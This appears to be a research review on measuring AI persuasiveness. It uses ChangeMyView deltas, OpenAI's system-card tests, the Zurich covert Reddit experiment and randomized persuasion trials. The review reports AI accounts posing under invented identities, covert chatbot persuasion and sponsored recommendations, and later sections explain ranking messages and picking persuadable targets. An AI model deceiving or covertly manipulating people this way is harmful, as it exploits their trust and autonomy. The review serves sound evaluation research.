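They then predicted which debater more voters would find convincing. The full model had a macro-F1 of 0.656. Replacing the linked traits with a plain list of categories lowered the score to 0.570, while removing the arguments lowered it only to 0.638 and removing the topic information only to 0.642. Knowing that someone is conservative was therefore more useful when the model also had information about what conservatives tend to think of related issues. However, the traits describe the debaters as well as the voters, so not all of the gain comes from information about the voters.

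Zhao and colleagues also tested topics with fewer than 20 debates in the training data. Macro-F1 on these topics rose from 0.584 to 0.601 with the lists of numbers for issues, but there were only 131 test debates, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why voters differ from original posters

The Debate.org results don't transfer directly to deltas. Debate.org voters watch two people argue and can side with the one they already agree with. On ChangeMyView, the original poster has defended a view in public and every challenger is supposed to argue against some part of it, so a liberal poster reading objections to a liberal position can't simply pick the liberal side.

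On Debate.org, many listeners judge the same text, so only information about the listeners can explain why they disagree. ChangeMyView has one listener, the original poster, judging many comments, so the poster's traits help prediction only if the model relates them to what each comment argues. This difference alone could make listener information much more useful for prediction on Debate.org than on ChangeMyView, even if beliefs influenced people equally on both sites.

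Debate.org users state their own politics, although Durmus (2021) points out in *Towards Understanding Persuasion in Computational Argumentation* that the site does not check profiles and that its users are mostly American. A ChangeMyView profile is instead a language model's guess from the user's past writing. Guesses can still recover some declared beliefs. A model in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) estimated a single number for each Debate.org audience member, and these numbers largely separated self-declared liberals from conservatives.

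The effect of politics may also differ between studies. Beliefs were most useful in political debates on Debate.org, but when Park and colleagues trained their profiler for Llama-3.1-8B, predictions improved only on non-political posts. They suggest that group identity dominates political persuasion, but the test set had about 46 political posts, so the result could also be due to chance. The study also compared profiles from the trained and untrained profiler, so it does not show that profiles are useless for politics.

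### A fair comparison

To find out which source helps most, researchers would have to give the same model the same posts and comments and change only the added text. They could use comments from exchanges with several turns, written to posters who had discussed both the subject of the post and other subjects before. Each comment would go through the model several times, with one of the following:

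- no added text
- the thread, ending just before the comment
- the poster's same-topic history
- the poster's other-topic history
- another poster's history

The last condition adapts the swap that Zhang and colleagues used to check whether the poster's own history mattered.

The added texts should be equally long, so if a thread has only 200 words before the comment, each history should also have 200. Researchers should also process them the same way, either leaving all of them unedited or training a summarizer for each. Someone would need to judge whether each record concerns the specific subject of the post, because broad categories such as "political" would mix same-topic and other-topic history.

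AUC, calculated separately for each post's comments, would be a suitable score. The test would also need far more data than Park and colleagues had. Reducing the margin of error on each AUC from about 0.03 to 0.01 would take roughly nine times as many comments, from many more posters.

A further condition could fill half of the same space with the thread and half with history, to test whether the two sources complement each other. If the mixture led to better predictions than the same amount of text from either source alone, each source would contain useful information that the other lacked.

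## How has ChangeMyView been used to measure the persuasiveness of language models?

Researchers have used ChangeMyView in three ways to test how persuasive language models are. OpenAI had models write replies to existing posts and asked people to rate them alongside human replies. A team at the University of Zurich posted model-written comments on the live forum and counted the deltas. Other researchers have asked a model to judge arguments or play the original poster. Only the live experiment recorded whether the original posters themselves changed their views, and they did not know they were talking to AI.

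### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI publishes a "system card" with each major model, describing the safety tests it ran. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024 describes a test built on the forum, which works in five steps:

1. OpenAI collects existing posts.
2. It collects "existing persuasive human responses" to serve as a baseline.
3. It asks models to write replies that would change the original poster's mind.
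4. Human evaluators read a post with a human or model-written reply and rate the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5.
5. OpenAI collects 3,000 of these ratings and compares the scores of the two kinds of reply.

The ratings in this test are bystanders' judgments, like those of the military reservists in the study by Guo and colleagues, and no one awards a delta. In OpenAI's example, a poster argues that guests should take their shoes off by default because shoes carry dirt. An evaluator who has always kept their shoes on can give a rebuttal full marks without changing their mind. OpenAI doesn't say who the evaluators were or whether they agreed with the posts, and the card doesn't include the scoring rubric.

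OpenAI also doesn't explain what made the human replies "persuasive". They may all have won deltas, in which case the models were competing against the forum's most successful arguments, but OpenAI defines its score using only the phrase "a randomly selected human response". This matters because, in the reservists' average ratings, comments with a delta beat comments without one about 77% of the time. If OpenAI's baseline was ordinary comments and its evaluators were similar to the reservists, a model scoring 78% would be about as good as a typical human comment that won a delta.

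OpenAI ran the test again for its *o1 System Card* (2024), the December version that covers the finished o1 model. The *o3-mini System Card* and *Deep Research System Card*, both from early 2025, also include the test. (Deep research is a system that searches the web and writes long reports.) The table shows the chance that a model's reply is rated higher than a human's. Where there are two figures, the first is for the model before OpenAI added safety measures.

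| Model | September 2024 | December 2024 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% | – | – |
| o1-mini | 68.4% / 69.5% | 80–90% | – |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 80–90% | 80–90% |
| o1-preview | 75.7% / 81.8% | 80–90% | – |
| o1 | – | 80–90% | 80–90% |
| o3-mini | – | – | 80–90% |
| Deep research | – | – | 80–90% |

Between September and December, o1-mini's score rose from just under 70% to the 80–90% range. OpenAI explains that it tested newer versions of GPT-4o and o1-preview, but gives no such reason for o1-mini. The ranges are approximate, since OpenAI describes o1-mini as in the 70–80% range in the September card. Even so, a jump this large suggests that the evaluators, the human replies or the procedure changed, so scores from different cards may not be comparable.

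Small differences within a card may not mean much either. If OpenAI divided the 3,000 September ratings evenly among the six model versions and the human replies, each score has a margin of error of about three points, which is too wide to separate GPT-4o from either version of o1-preview.

### Reading the percentile

OpenAI calls its score a percentile but calculates it the same way as AUC, so a model can score well by beating human replies often, even if only narrowly. Suppose half of the human replies get a 2, the other half get a 3, and the model always gets a 3. The model wins half of the comparisons and ties the rest. If a tie counts as half a win, it scores 75%, although its replies are only half a point better on average and none is rated above the middle of the scale.

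The scale may also make the highest scores unreachable. OpenAI reserves the phrase "clear superhuman performance" for scores above 95%. If evaluators give a 5 to one human reply in ten, a model that always gets a 5 wins 90% of its comparisons and ties the other 10%, for a score of 95% with ties counted as half a win. If human replies get a 5 more often, no model can reach 95%. OpenAI doesn't publish the distribution of ratings, so readers can't check whether this happened.

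OpenAI concludes that o1 is "similarly persuasive to human-written text" and "does not outperform top human writers". The first claim is an odd description of a model that beats human replies in 80–90% of comparisons. The second claim may be true, but none of the cards describes a separate comparison with top writers.

The September card includes one check on the results, a second test in which evaluators chose the more persuasive of two short political messages written by different models. In both tests, o1-preview with safety measures did best, followed by GPT-4o and then o1-preview without safety measures. OpenAI takes this matching order as a sign that the evaluations are robust. But the differences were small, and both tests rely on what readers find persuasive, so their agreement doesn't show that original posters would have responded in the same way.

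### Why OpenAI stopped relying on the test

By February 2025, OpenAI had doubts about this approach. In the deep research card, it writes that real-world persuasion depends on more than good arguments, including how a campaign personalizes and distributes its messages and presents them over time. The influence operations it had detected often relied on repeated exposure or emotional dependence. Rating a single reply to a single post does not measure any of these factors.

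OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from the same month, repeats these doubts and leaves out the ChangeMyView test. Its persuasion section has only two games, in which GPT-4o replaces the human target. In one, the tested model plays a con artist who tries to get money from GPT-4o, which has been told that it received $100. In the other, the tested model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret word without GPT-4o guessing the word.

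The games distinguish between models that score similarly on the ChangeMyView test. In the deep research card, o3-mini won the secret-word game 62% of the time and deep research won it 24% of the time, although both scored in the 80–90% range on ChangeMyView. But the games measure what works on GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 got a payment in 57% of its conversations, partly by asking for just two or three dollars, and it is unclear whether people would respond to that tactic the same way.

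The same doubt applies when researchers use a model in place of the original poster. The best AUC that Park and colleagues achieved this way was 0.683. A model that often incorrectly predicts which human arguments won deltas is a poor way to measure whether a new model's arguments would win them.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that determines which dangerous abilities it tests for. The framework now tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI states that persuasion does not fit the criteria but doesn't specify which ones it fails. It also argues that many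 of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as ways to trace the origin of online content.

Persuasion is also absent from the framework's second list, which covers risks that need more research before OpenAI can track them. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company will instead handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer assess models for this risk before releasing them. The company could still run the ChangeMyView test privately, but its framework no longer calls for a persuasion test.

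Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI should have kept persuasion in its framework. He considered its inclusion one of the first version's strengths and said other companies' frameworks lacked it. OpenAI's criticism of its own test is convincing, but it supports building a better test as much as having none. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, still found it surprisingly hard to establish how persuasive current models are, and thought this was less well understood than their abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

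### The Zurich experiment

The Zurich researchers tested models on original posters who were still deciding whether to change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran accounts that posted comments without disclosing that AI had written them. They described the experiment in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, while it was still running.

For each new post, the system first checked whether a model could answer it without knowing about events after December 2023. It then assigned the post at random to one of three conditions:

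- **Generic.** The models received only the title and text of the post.
- **Personalized.** They also received a user profile with the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-style.** A version of GPT-4o, trained further on comments that had won deltas, wrote the reply.

The first two conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In every condition, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model compared them in pairs until one was left. A researcher reviewed each comment before it appeared, usually within about half an hour of the post.

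The table gives the share of comments that won a delta. The last two columns show where each condition would rank among individual users who had written at least 30 comments on the forum in the previous year. "Experts" are those who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

| Comments | Won a delta | 95% interval | Percentile, all users | Percentile, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
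| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Community-style | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

The researchers conclude that language models can surpass "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness" in real settings. They also suggest that the models are approaching a level that some experts associate with existential risk.

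### Which comparisons were random?

Only the comparisons among the three AI conditions were randomized. Personalization made little observed difference (18.0% against 16.8%), but with about 160 posts in each condition, the margin of error on that difference is about eight points, so the profiles could have helped or hurt by a meaningful amount. The result fits Park and colleagues' finding that demographic profiles barely improve predictions of deltas.

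Training on winning comments seems to have made the models less persuasive. The community-style replies won deltas about half as often as the generic ones, a difference just large enough to be unlikely to be due to chance. The trained model may have copied the style of successful comments without the knowledge or timing that made them successful. The difference could also have arisen because the generic replies came from a choice of three models, while the community-style ones came only from GPT-4o. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

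The experiment also can't show whether choosing among 16 candidates helped, because every condition included this step. Labruna and colleagues found that language models picked the winning argument in 56–60% of pairs. If the judge chose the better reply 58% of the time in each of the four rounds, the best candidate would win the tournament about 11% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

The comparison with people was not random. Human challengers chose which posts to answer and when to answer them, and the team had no condition in which its accounts posted arguments written by people. Several differences could have favored the AI comments:

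- **Effort.** The human figure covers all top-level comments, including clarifying questions and hasty replies. Every AI comment was a full attempt to persuade.
- **Timing.** AI comments appeared early, and early challengers win more deltas. The researchers report that their results hold after adjusting for the time between post and comment, but the abstract gives no figures for this.
- **Selection of posts.** The AI accounts skipped posts about recent events. The abstract doesn't state whether the human figure leaves out the same posts.

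The researchers counted a human comment as successful if anyone won a delta anywhere in the thread below it, a choice that worked in the opposite direction.

A less obvious problem is that the AI accounts left one comment per post, while the human figure pools all comments. Suppose one post has five human top-level comments, another has 45, and one comment on each wins a delta. The pooled human success rate is 2 out of 50, or 4%. An AI account that left one comment on each post and did as well as the average human there would average 11%, from a 20% chance on the first post and a 2% chance on the second. It would look almost three times as persuasive as people without being any better. The abstract mentions no adjustment for this.

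Ranking the models against individual users reduces the problem of hasty comments, because experts presumably take more care. But experts may prefer busy discussions, where each comment is less likely to earn a delta. The abstract doesn't state whether the individual success rates include replies deep in a thread, which rarely earn deltas and would lower the rates further.

Deleted posts add more uncertainty. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers excluded every post that was later deleted, which left 478. If the three conditions were about the same size, those 478 posts produced around 70 deltas. Even if none of the other 583 posts led to a delta, the AI success rate would be 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate, so deletions alone are unlikely to explain the gap. They could still exaggerate it, because posters who keep their posts up may be more engaged than those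 who don't. The three AI conditions could also have lost different kinds of posts, and the abstract gives no breakdown by condition.

The AI comments probably did better than the average human comment, but "three to six times" better is not a reliable estimate. The result is still unusual because it comes from a working forum. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world. The Zurich posters were real users defending views they had chosen, but they had also invited strangers to change their minds, which few targets of political persuasion do.

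### The objections and the fate of the paper

The team told the forum's moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after collecting the data, and the moderators informed users on 26 April. The moderators objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent, broken the rule against undisclosed AI and compiled personal information about posters. Some AI accounts had claimed false identities, including those of a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators filed a complaint with the university and asked it to prevent publication. They said they would have refused permission if the team had asked.

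Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, condemned the experiment on moral and legal grounds and said the company would make formal legal demands of the university and the researchers.

The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study. They argued that disclosure would have made it impossible, that a person had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. According to the extended abstract, the university's ethics committee had approved the study and the team planned to inform the community afterward.

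The university gave a more qualified account of that approval. It said the committee had called the project exceptionally challenging and had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. After the complaint, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It initially said that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate. As criticism grew, it announced that the researchers had decided not to publish and that it would review such studies more strictly.

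The argument that the comments had to be unlabeled is partly right. Posters may respond differently when they know a comment comes from a machine, so labels would have changed what the experiment measured. But this doesn't explain why the team couldn't ask the moderators first, as Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery did before hiding delta totals, or recruit volunteers who knew they might encounter AI. The moderators would probably have refused, but that is a reason to look for another design, since only they were in a position to object on the users' behalf.

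The moderators pointed to OpenAI's evaluation as proof that researchers can use the forum's data to study AI persuasion without experimenting on unknowing people. That evaluation is less intrusive, but it doesn't answer the same question, because its raters never held the views being challenged. Controlled trials with consenting participants, which the next section covers, come closer to answering it.

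If the experiences invented for the false identities won some of the deltas, the experiment also partly measured how well deception works. *ARGUS* found that comments with stories win more deltas, and a model can invent a relevant experience for any post. The abstract doesn't mention the false identities or compare comments that used them with comments that didn't, so without a full paper, outside researchers can't tell how many deltas depended on them.

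### Machine-written text in later datasets

The Zurich accounts posted fluent AI comments that collected deltas for months, and the researchers report that nobody on the forum voiced a suspicion that AI had written them. This is weak evidence that nobody suspected it, because the forum's rules forbid accusing others of bad faith. Public complaints are therefore not a reliable way to find such comments.

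The moderators published a list of the accounts, so anyone building a dataset can exclude their comments. But other people who use language models to write replies have no reason to identify themselves. Since ChatGPT became available in November 2022, researchers have not been able to assume that a person wrote a given comment.

Even a small share of AI comments can distort a dataset if they win deltas more often than human comments do. Suppose AI writes 5% of top-level comments and wins deltas 17% of the time, the rate for the Zurich experiment's generic condition, while human comments win 2.7% of the time. Out of 1,000 comments, the 50 from AI would earn about 8.5 deltas and the 950 from people about 26, so AI would have written about a quarter of the winning comments. A classifier trained on this data could score well by learning to recognize AI writing. Researchers might then mistake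 features of that writing, such as a tidy structure or a polite opening, for causes of persuasion among people.

AI accounts create a different problem for studies that use user history, because researchers who build a profile assume that one person with fairly stable beliefs wrote everything under a username. An AI account can claim to be a counselor in one discussion and a crime victim in the next, so features such as a challenger's personality or values would not describe a real person. Original posters can use AI too, and if a model writes someone's post, the wording is weaker evidence of how firmly that person holds the view.

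The risk varies among recent collections. In Zhang and colleagues' dataset, the posters' histories are almost entirely from before ChatGPT, but the test posts are from 2023 and 2024. The Zurich accounts could have commented only on posts from the last two months of that period, but other AI comments could appear throughout it.

Tests that compare models with people can also be skewed if language models wrote some of the "human" replies. In a test like OpenAI's, a strong model would then be compared partly with other models, which would pull its score toward 50% and make it look closer to human level than it is. OpenAI's cards don't give the dates of the posts and replies it used, so readers can't use them to judge how likely this is.

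Using only discussions from before November 2022 avoids nearly all of this but worsens the memory problem described earlier. Researchers who need recent data can report results separately for the periods before and after that date. If a feature such as polite wording predicts deltas only in the later period, AI writing may be the reason, but so may changes in the forum's users, rules and topics.

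## Do delta-based results agree with experiments that measure opinions directly?

Experiments that measure people's opinions before and after a conversation support several ChangeMyView findings. Language models can be more persuasive than people, informative arguments tend to persuade, and tailoring a message to its reader adds little. The experiments also measure how far opinions move and whether the change lasts, which deltas don't record. They suggest that persuasion works much better on people who have agreed to take part in an argument than on people who haven't.

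### Measuring a shift in opinion

In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign them to a persuasive conversation or a control group, which often discusses a neutral topic. Everyone rates the statement again afterward, and sometimes once more weeks or months later. Scientific American described one such study, in which more than 2,000 US adults rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump before and after chatting with a model that argued for one of them. Their ratings moved a couple of points toward that candidate.

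Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, and the control group shows how much ratings change without persuasion. For example, people who strongly support banning cars from their city center might start with an average rating of 80. If those who talk to a model then average 70 and the control group averages 78, the estimated effect is the 8-point difference.

On ChangeMyView, a poster whose support for the ban fell from 80 to 70 might award no delta because they still support it. Another poster might move only from 80 to 79 after learning that one street needs an exemption, but award a delta for the correction.

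This difference also affects comparisons between persuaders. Suppose posters award a delta when their view moves by at least 25 points, and shifts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If human replies move posters by 5 points on average, 2.3% of them award a delta. If AI replies move posters by 10 points on average, 6.7% do. Doubling the average shift nearly triples the delta rate. So the Zurich experiment's report that AI earned deltas at three to six times the human rate wouldn't mean that AI moved opinions three to six times as far, even if the experiment had no other problems.

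Averages hide which people changed their opinions. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants for a new rating after every message from GPT-5. They sorted 84 people into two clusters: those whose ratings barely moved, and those whose ratings moved a lot early on and then drifted partway back. The sorting method divides any group of people into clusters, so this doesn't prove that there are two types of people. If original posters behave like the second cluster, a poster who awards a delta straight after a strong reply may do so near the peak of the change.

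### What makes a model more persuasive?

The largest of these experiments is reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. UK adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. The preprint reports 76,977 participants, while Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, gives more than 42,000. The difference may be because some people took part more than once.

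The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what increased the shift in opinion:

| Change | Added effect, in points on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | +2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.59 |
| Choosing the best of 12 or more candidate replies, open models | +2.32 |
| Choosing the best of 12 or 20 candidate replies, commercial models | +0.63 |
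| Further training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) |
| Personalization | +0.43 |

Personalization took three forms. The simplest gave the model the participant's starting rating and a written explanation of it. The other two added nine facts, such as age, gender and party, and used all of this information to train either the model itself or a second model that chose among its replies. Personalization increased the persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method in any of the studies added more than one point. The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points, so the gain from personalization was roughly a twentieth of that.

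This helps to interpret the Zurich experiment. Personalization probably does have an effect, but a few hundred posts were too few to show whether the experiment's user profiles helped. Original posts on ChangeMyView also have to state the view and the reasons for it, so every challenger already has the information that the simplest method supplied, and a user profile can only add to it.

The two experiments also agree that training a model on successful arguments is not enough to make it more persuasive. In the Zurich experiment, the model trained on winning comments earned fewer deltas than the models without that training. In the 2025 trial, training on persuasive conversations made the models' claims more accurate but had no clear effect on persuasion.

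Winning arguments on the forum tend to be longer and contain more links, and the evidence on information is consistent with this. Across the conditions of the 2025 trial, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further opinion shift of about 0.3 points. There is less support for using stories and shared values to persuade. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. *ARGUS* found that comments with stories had much higher odds of a delta, but it compared comments that people chose to write, whereas the 2025 trial assigned the strategies at random.

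Arguments with more information could be less accurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. Deltas don't measure accuracy, since a poster can award one for a false claim.

Most tests on ChangeMyView data evaluate written comments, and the trial suggests that such tests understate how persuasive a model can be in conversation. GPT-4o shifted people's opinions 41% more through conversation than through a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 shifted them 52% more.

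### AI against expert persuaders

OpenAI's evaluation compared models with Reddit users, whose effort and skill varied. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who had trained for the task and had money at stake. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or a machine.

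AI shifted opinions 8.2 points more than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 points more than professional canvassers and 5.6 points more than the winners of a persuasion tournament. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, which was 4.6 points less than AI.

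These results agree with the Zurich experiment that AI persuades better than people, but they show a smaller gap. They are also much stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned people to persuaders. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a person.

The advantage seems to come from how much the models can write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, and it made 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

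The limits on speed and length changed several things at once, so this test alone can't show that the claims were responsible. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. The average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion between 13 groups of conversations, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were poor at noticing when their partner's claims were false.

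Challengers on the forum can spend hours on a comment and paste in prepared material, but the experiment prevented both. Human challengers may therefore be at less of a disadvantage on the forum, though few are likely to write a comment with 37 checkable claims.

### Lasting change and action

In the 2025 trial, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months after the conversations, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a single conversation with a chatbot changed attitudes, but the changes had disappeared by the follow-up.

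If original posters' changes of view fade at a rate similar to survey participants', many deltas record a change that mostly disappears within a year. But the change could last longer in posters, because they chose the topic, defended their view in writing and explained publicly why they had changed it.

Participants might also report a shift because they think the researchers want one. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* cites evidence that revealing an experiment's purpose, or paying people to give the expected answer, has little effect on results. The effects that lasted for months in the 2026 study are also hard to explain this way.

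A change of opinion may not lead to action either. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Telling the model to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points.

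The two effects had almost no correlation (0.05 across 15 conditions and 0.18 across eight strategies). With so few conditions, a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected. Still, the arguments that win deltas may not be the ones that get people to donate or vote.

### Persuasion that nobody asked for

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who knew they were entering a discussion and were paid to stay in it. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that agreement. Kalla assigned 3,160 people at random to one of three groups:

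- The first used a chatbot for eight weeks that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.
- The second used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

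Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an open argument. That seems right for ordinary political chat, but the gap may have more than one cause. People who rarely mentioned economic policy would have received little persuasion in eight weeks. And if participants gave their ratings soon after the open conversation, its effect had little time to fade.

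ChangeMyView is much closer to the open conversation, because its posters ask to be challenged. The Zurich accounts hid that AI wrote their comments, but not that the comments were meant to persuade. Their high delta rate is therefore little evidence about the kind of covert persuasion Kalla tested.

Campaigns also struggle to get people to listen. Tadepalli cites a 2026 campaign in which only 1.7% of targeted voters answered its chatbot. If everyone who answered had moved by 10 points, the average shift across all targeted voters would have been 0.17 points. Simon reports an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

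Covert influence can work better when people's views are less settled. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a language model. Without telling them, the researchers had marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Persuasion by the model nearly tripled the rate at which people chose those books. This doesn't contradict Kalla's result, because choosing a book doesn't require anyone to give up an opinion, but it suggests that the risk depends on the kind of decision.

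### Predicting a change of mind and causing one

Studies of user history can support the claim that history helps predict who will change their mind or the claim that it helps someone write a more persuasive message, but evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second.

Suppose a model uses posters' histories to sort them into an open group and a stubborn group of 100 people each, and the same message persuades 20 people in the open group and two in the stubborn group. Group membership alone then predicts the outcome with an AUC of 0.73, higher than any that Park and colleagues achieved with profiles. But if no other message would do better with either group, the histories don't help a writer choose what to say. Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages.

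The studies of posters' histories described earlier reasonably support the first claim, though their predictions were weak. Experiments also show that some people are easier to persuade. In the 2025 trial, participants who initially disagreed shifted by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 points among all participants.

The best evidence for the second claim is the gain of 0.43 points, which shows that personal information can help a little. But neither the 2025 trial nor the Zurich experiment gave a model years of someone's writing and asked it to find the arguments that had convinced them before. Zhang and colleagues used such histories, but only to rank existing replies.

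A direct test would have a model reply to the same post three times: with the poster's own history, with a stranger's history and with no history. A consenting participant would then read one of the replies, chosen at random. Comparing the effects of the first two replies would show what information about that particular person adds.

### Ranking messages for a target

Someone can use a prediction model to persuade people by generating many messages, scoring them and sending the best one. In the 2025 trial, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. Using it to choose among replies raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to 9. This matched or exceeded the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

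Even an unreliable predictor can help with this. If the true effects of the candidate messages follow a bell curve, the expected gain from picking the top-scoring one is about

gain = r × s × m,

where r is the correlation between the scores and the true effects, s is the standard deviation of those effects, and m is the average height of the best of n random draws from a standard bell curve. For 16 candidates, m is about 1.77. With r = 0.3 and s = 2 points, the gain is about 1.1 points. A predictor this weak puts two messages in the right order only about 60% of the time.

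If the candidates are so alike that s is only 0.5 points, the gain falls below 0.3. This may be why ranking helped the commercial models less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, which leaves the predictor less to choose from.

Models trained on deltas order about 60–65% of matched pairs of arguments correctly, so they might also be useful for ranking candidate arguments generated by a single model. However, those candidates probably differ less, and in other ways, than forum arguments written by different people. A ranker trained on the forum would also have learned what persuades people who asked to be challenged.

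Adding personal data to the ranker, one of the three personalization methods, also gained less than a point. For someone with bad intentions, history may be more useful for choosing whom to contact. In the example above, sending the message to 100 people from the open group would persuade 20, compared with 11 if the 100 were drawn evenly from both groups. The best targets also depend on the aim. In the petition study, attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who did.

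Developers can make misuse harder. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less able to promote the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. But someone running a downloaded model can leave out that instruction and may be able to train the model not to refuse.

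Restricting access to training data is another possible control. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly because conversations labeled with changes in opinion could help people train persuasive models. ChangeMyView discussions and their deltas are already public. Deltas are cruder labels, but anyone releasing a better ranker or a large set of user profiles should consider the same risk.

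### What can a delta-based benchmark tell a safety evaluator?

A benchmark built from past discussions is cheap and exposes nobody to new attempts at persuasion. It can support some conclusions about a model but not others:

| Question about a model | Can past deltas answer it? | What would answer it better |
|---|---|---|
| Can it recognize arguments that persuaded posters? | Yes, with matched pairs and controls for length and memory | – |
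| Does user history improve its predictions? | Yes, if a stranger's history serves as a control | – |
| Can it write persuasive arguments? | No, because nobody in the data responded to its arguments | A randomized trial with consenting participants |
| How far does it move opinions, and for how long? | No | Ratings before and after, a control group and a follow-up |
| Does personal information make its messages more persuasive? | No | Random assignment to tailored or generic messages |
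| Can it persuade people who did not ask for a debate? | No | A field experiment |
| Does it persuade with true claims? | No | Fact-checking of its messages |
| Can it get people to act? | No | A measure of real behavior, such as donations |

Instead of running trials, evaluators could have a language model play the person being persuaded. Moore and colleagues found that ordinary language models did not reproduce how people change their beliefs, and that the choice of simulated person affected which persuader looked best. They built a simulator that tracks related beliefs, and another language model rated its conversations about as human as real ones. Because that rating came from a model, evaluators would still need to check the simulator's rankings of persuaders against real changes of opinion.

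In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, the research organization FAR.AI argues that evaluators should check whether a model is willing to attempt harmful persuasion, as well as whether it succeeds. On a subject such as terrorism, a model that tries to persuade everyone could do serious damage even if it rarely succeeds. We can't measure this willingness with ChangeMyView data, because every challenger was supposed to be trying to persuade someone.
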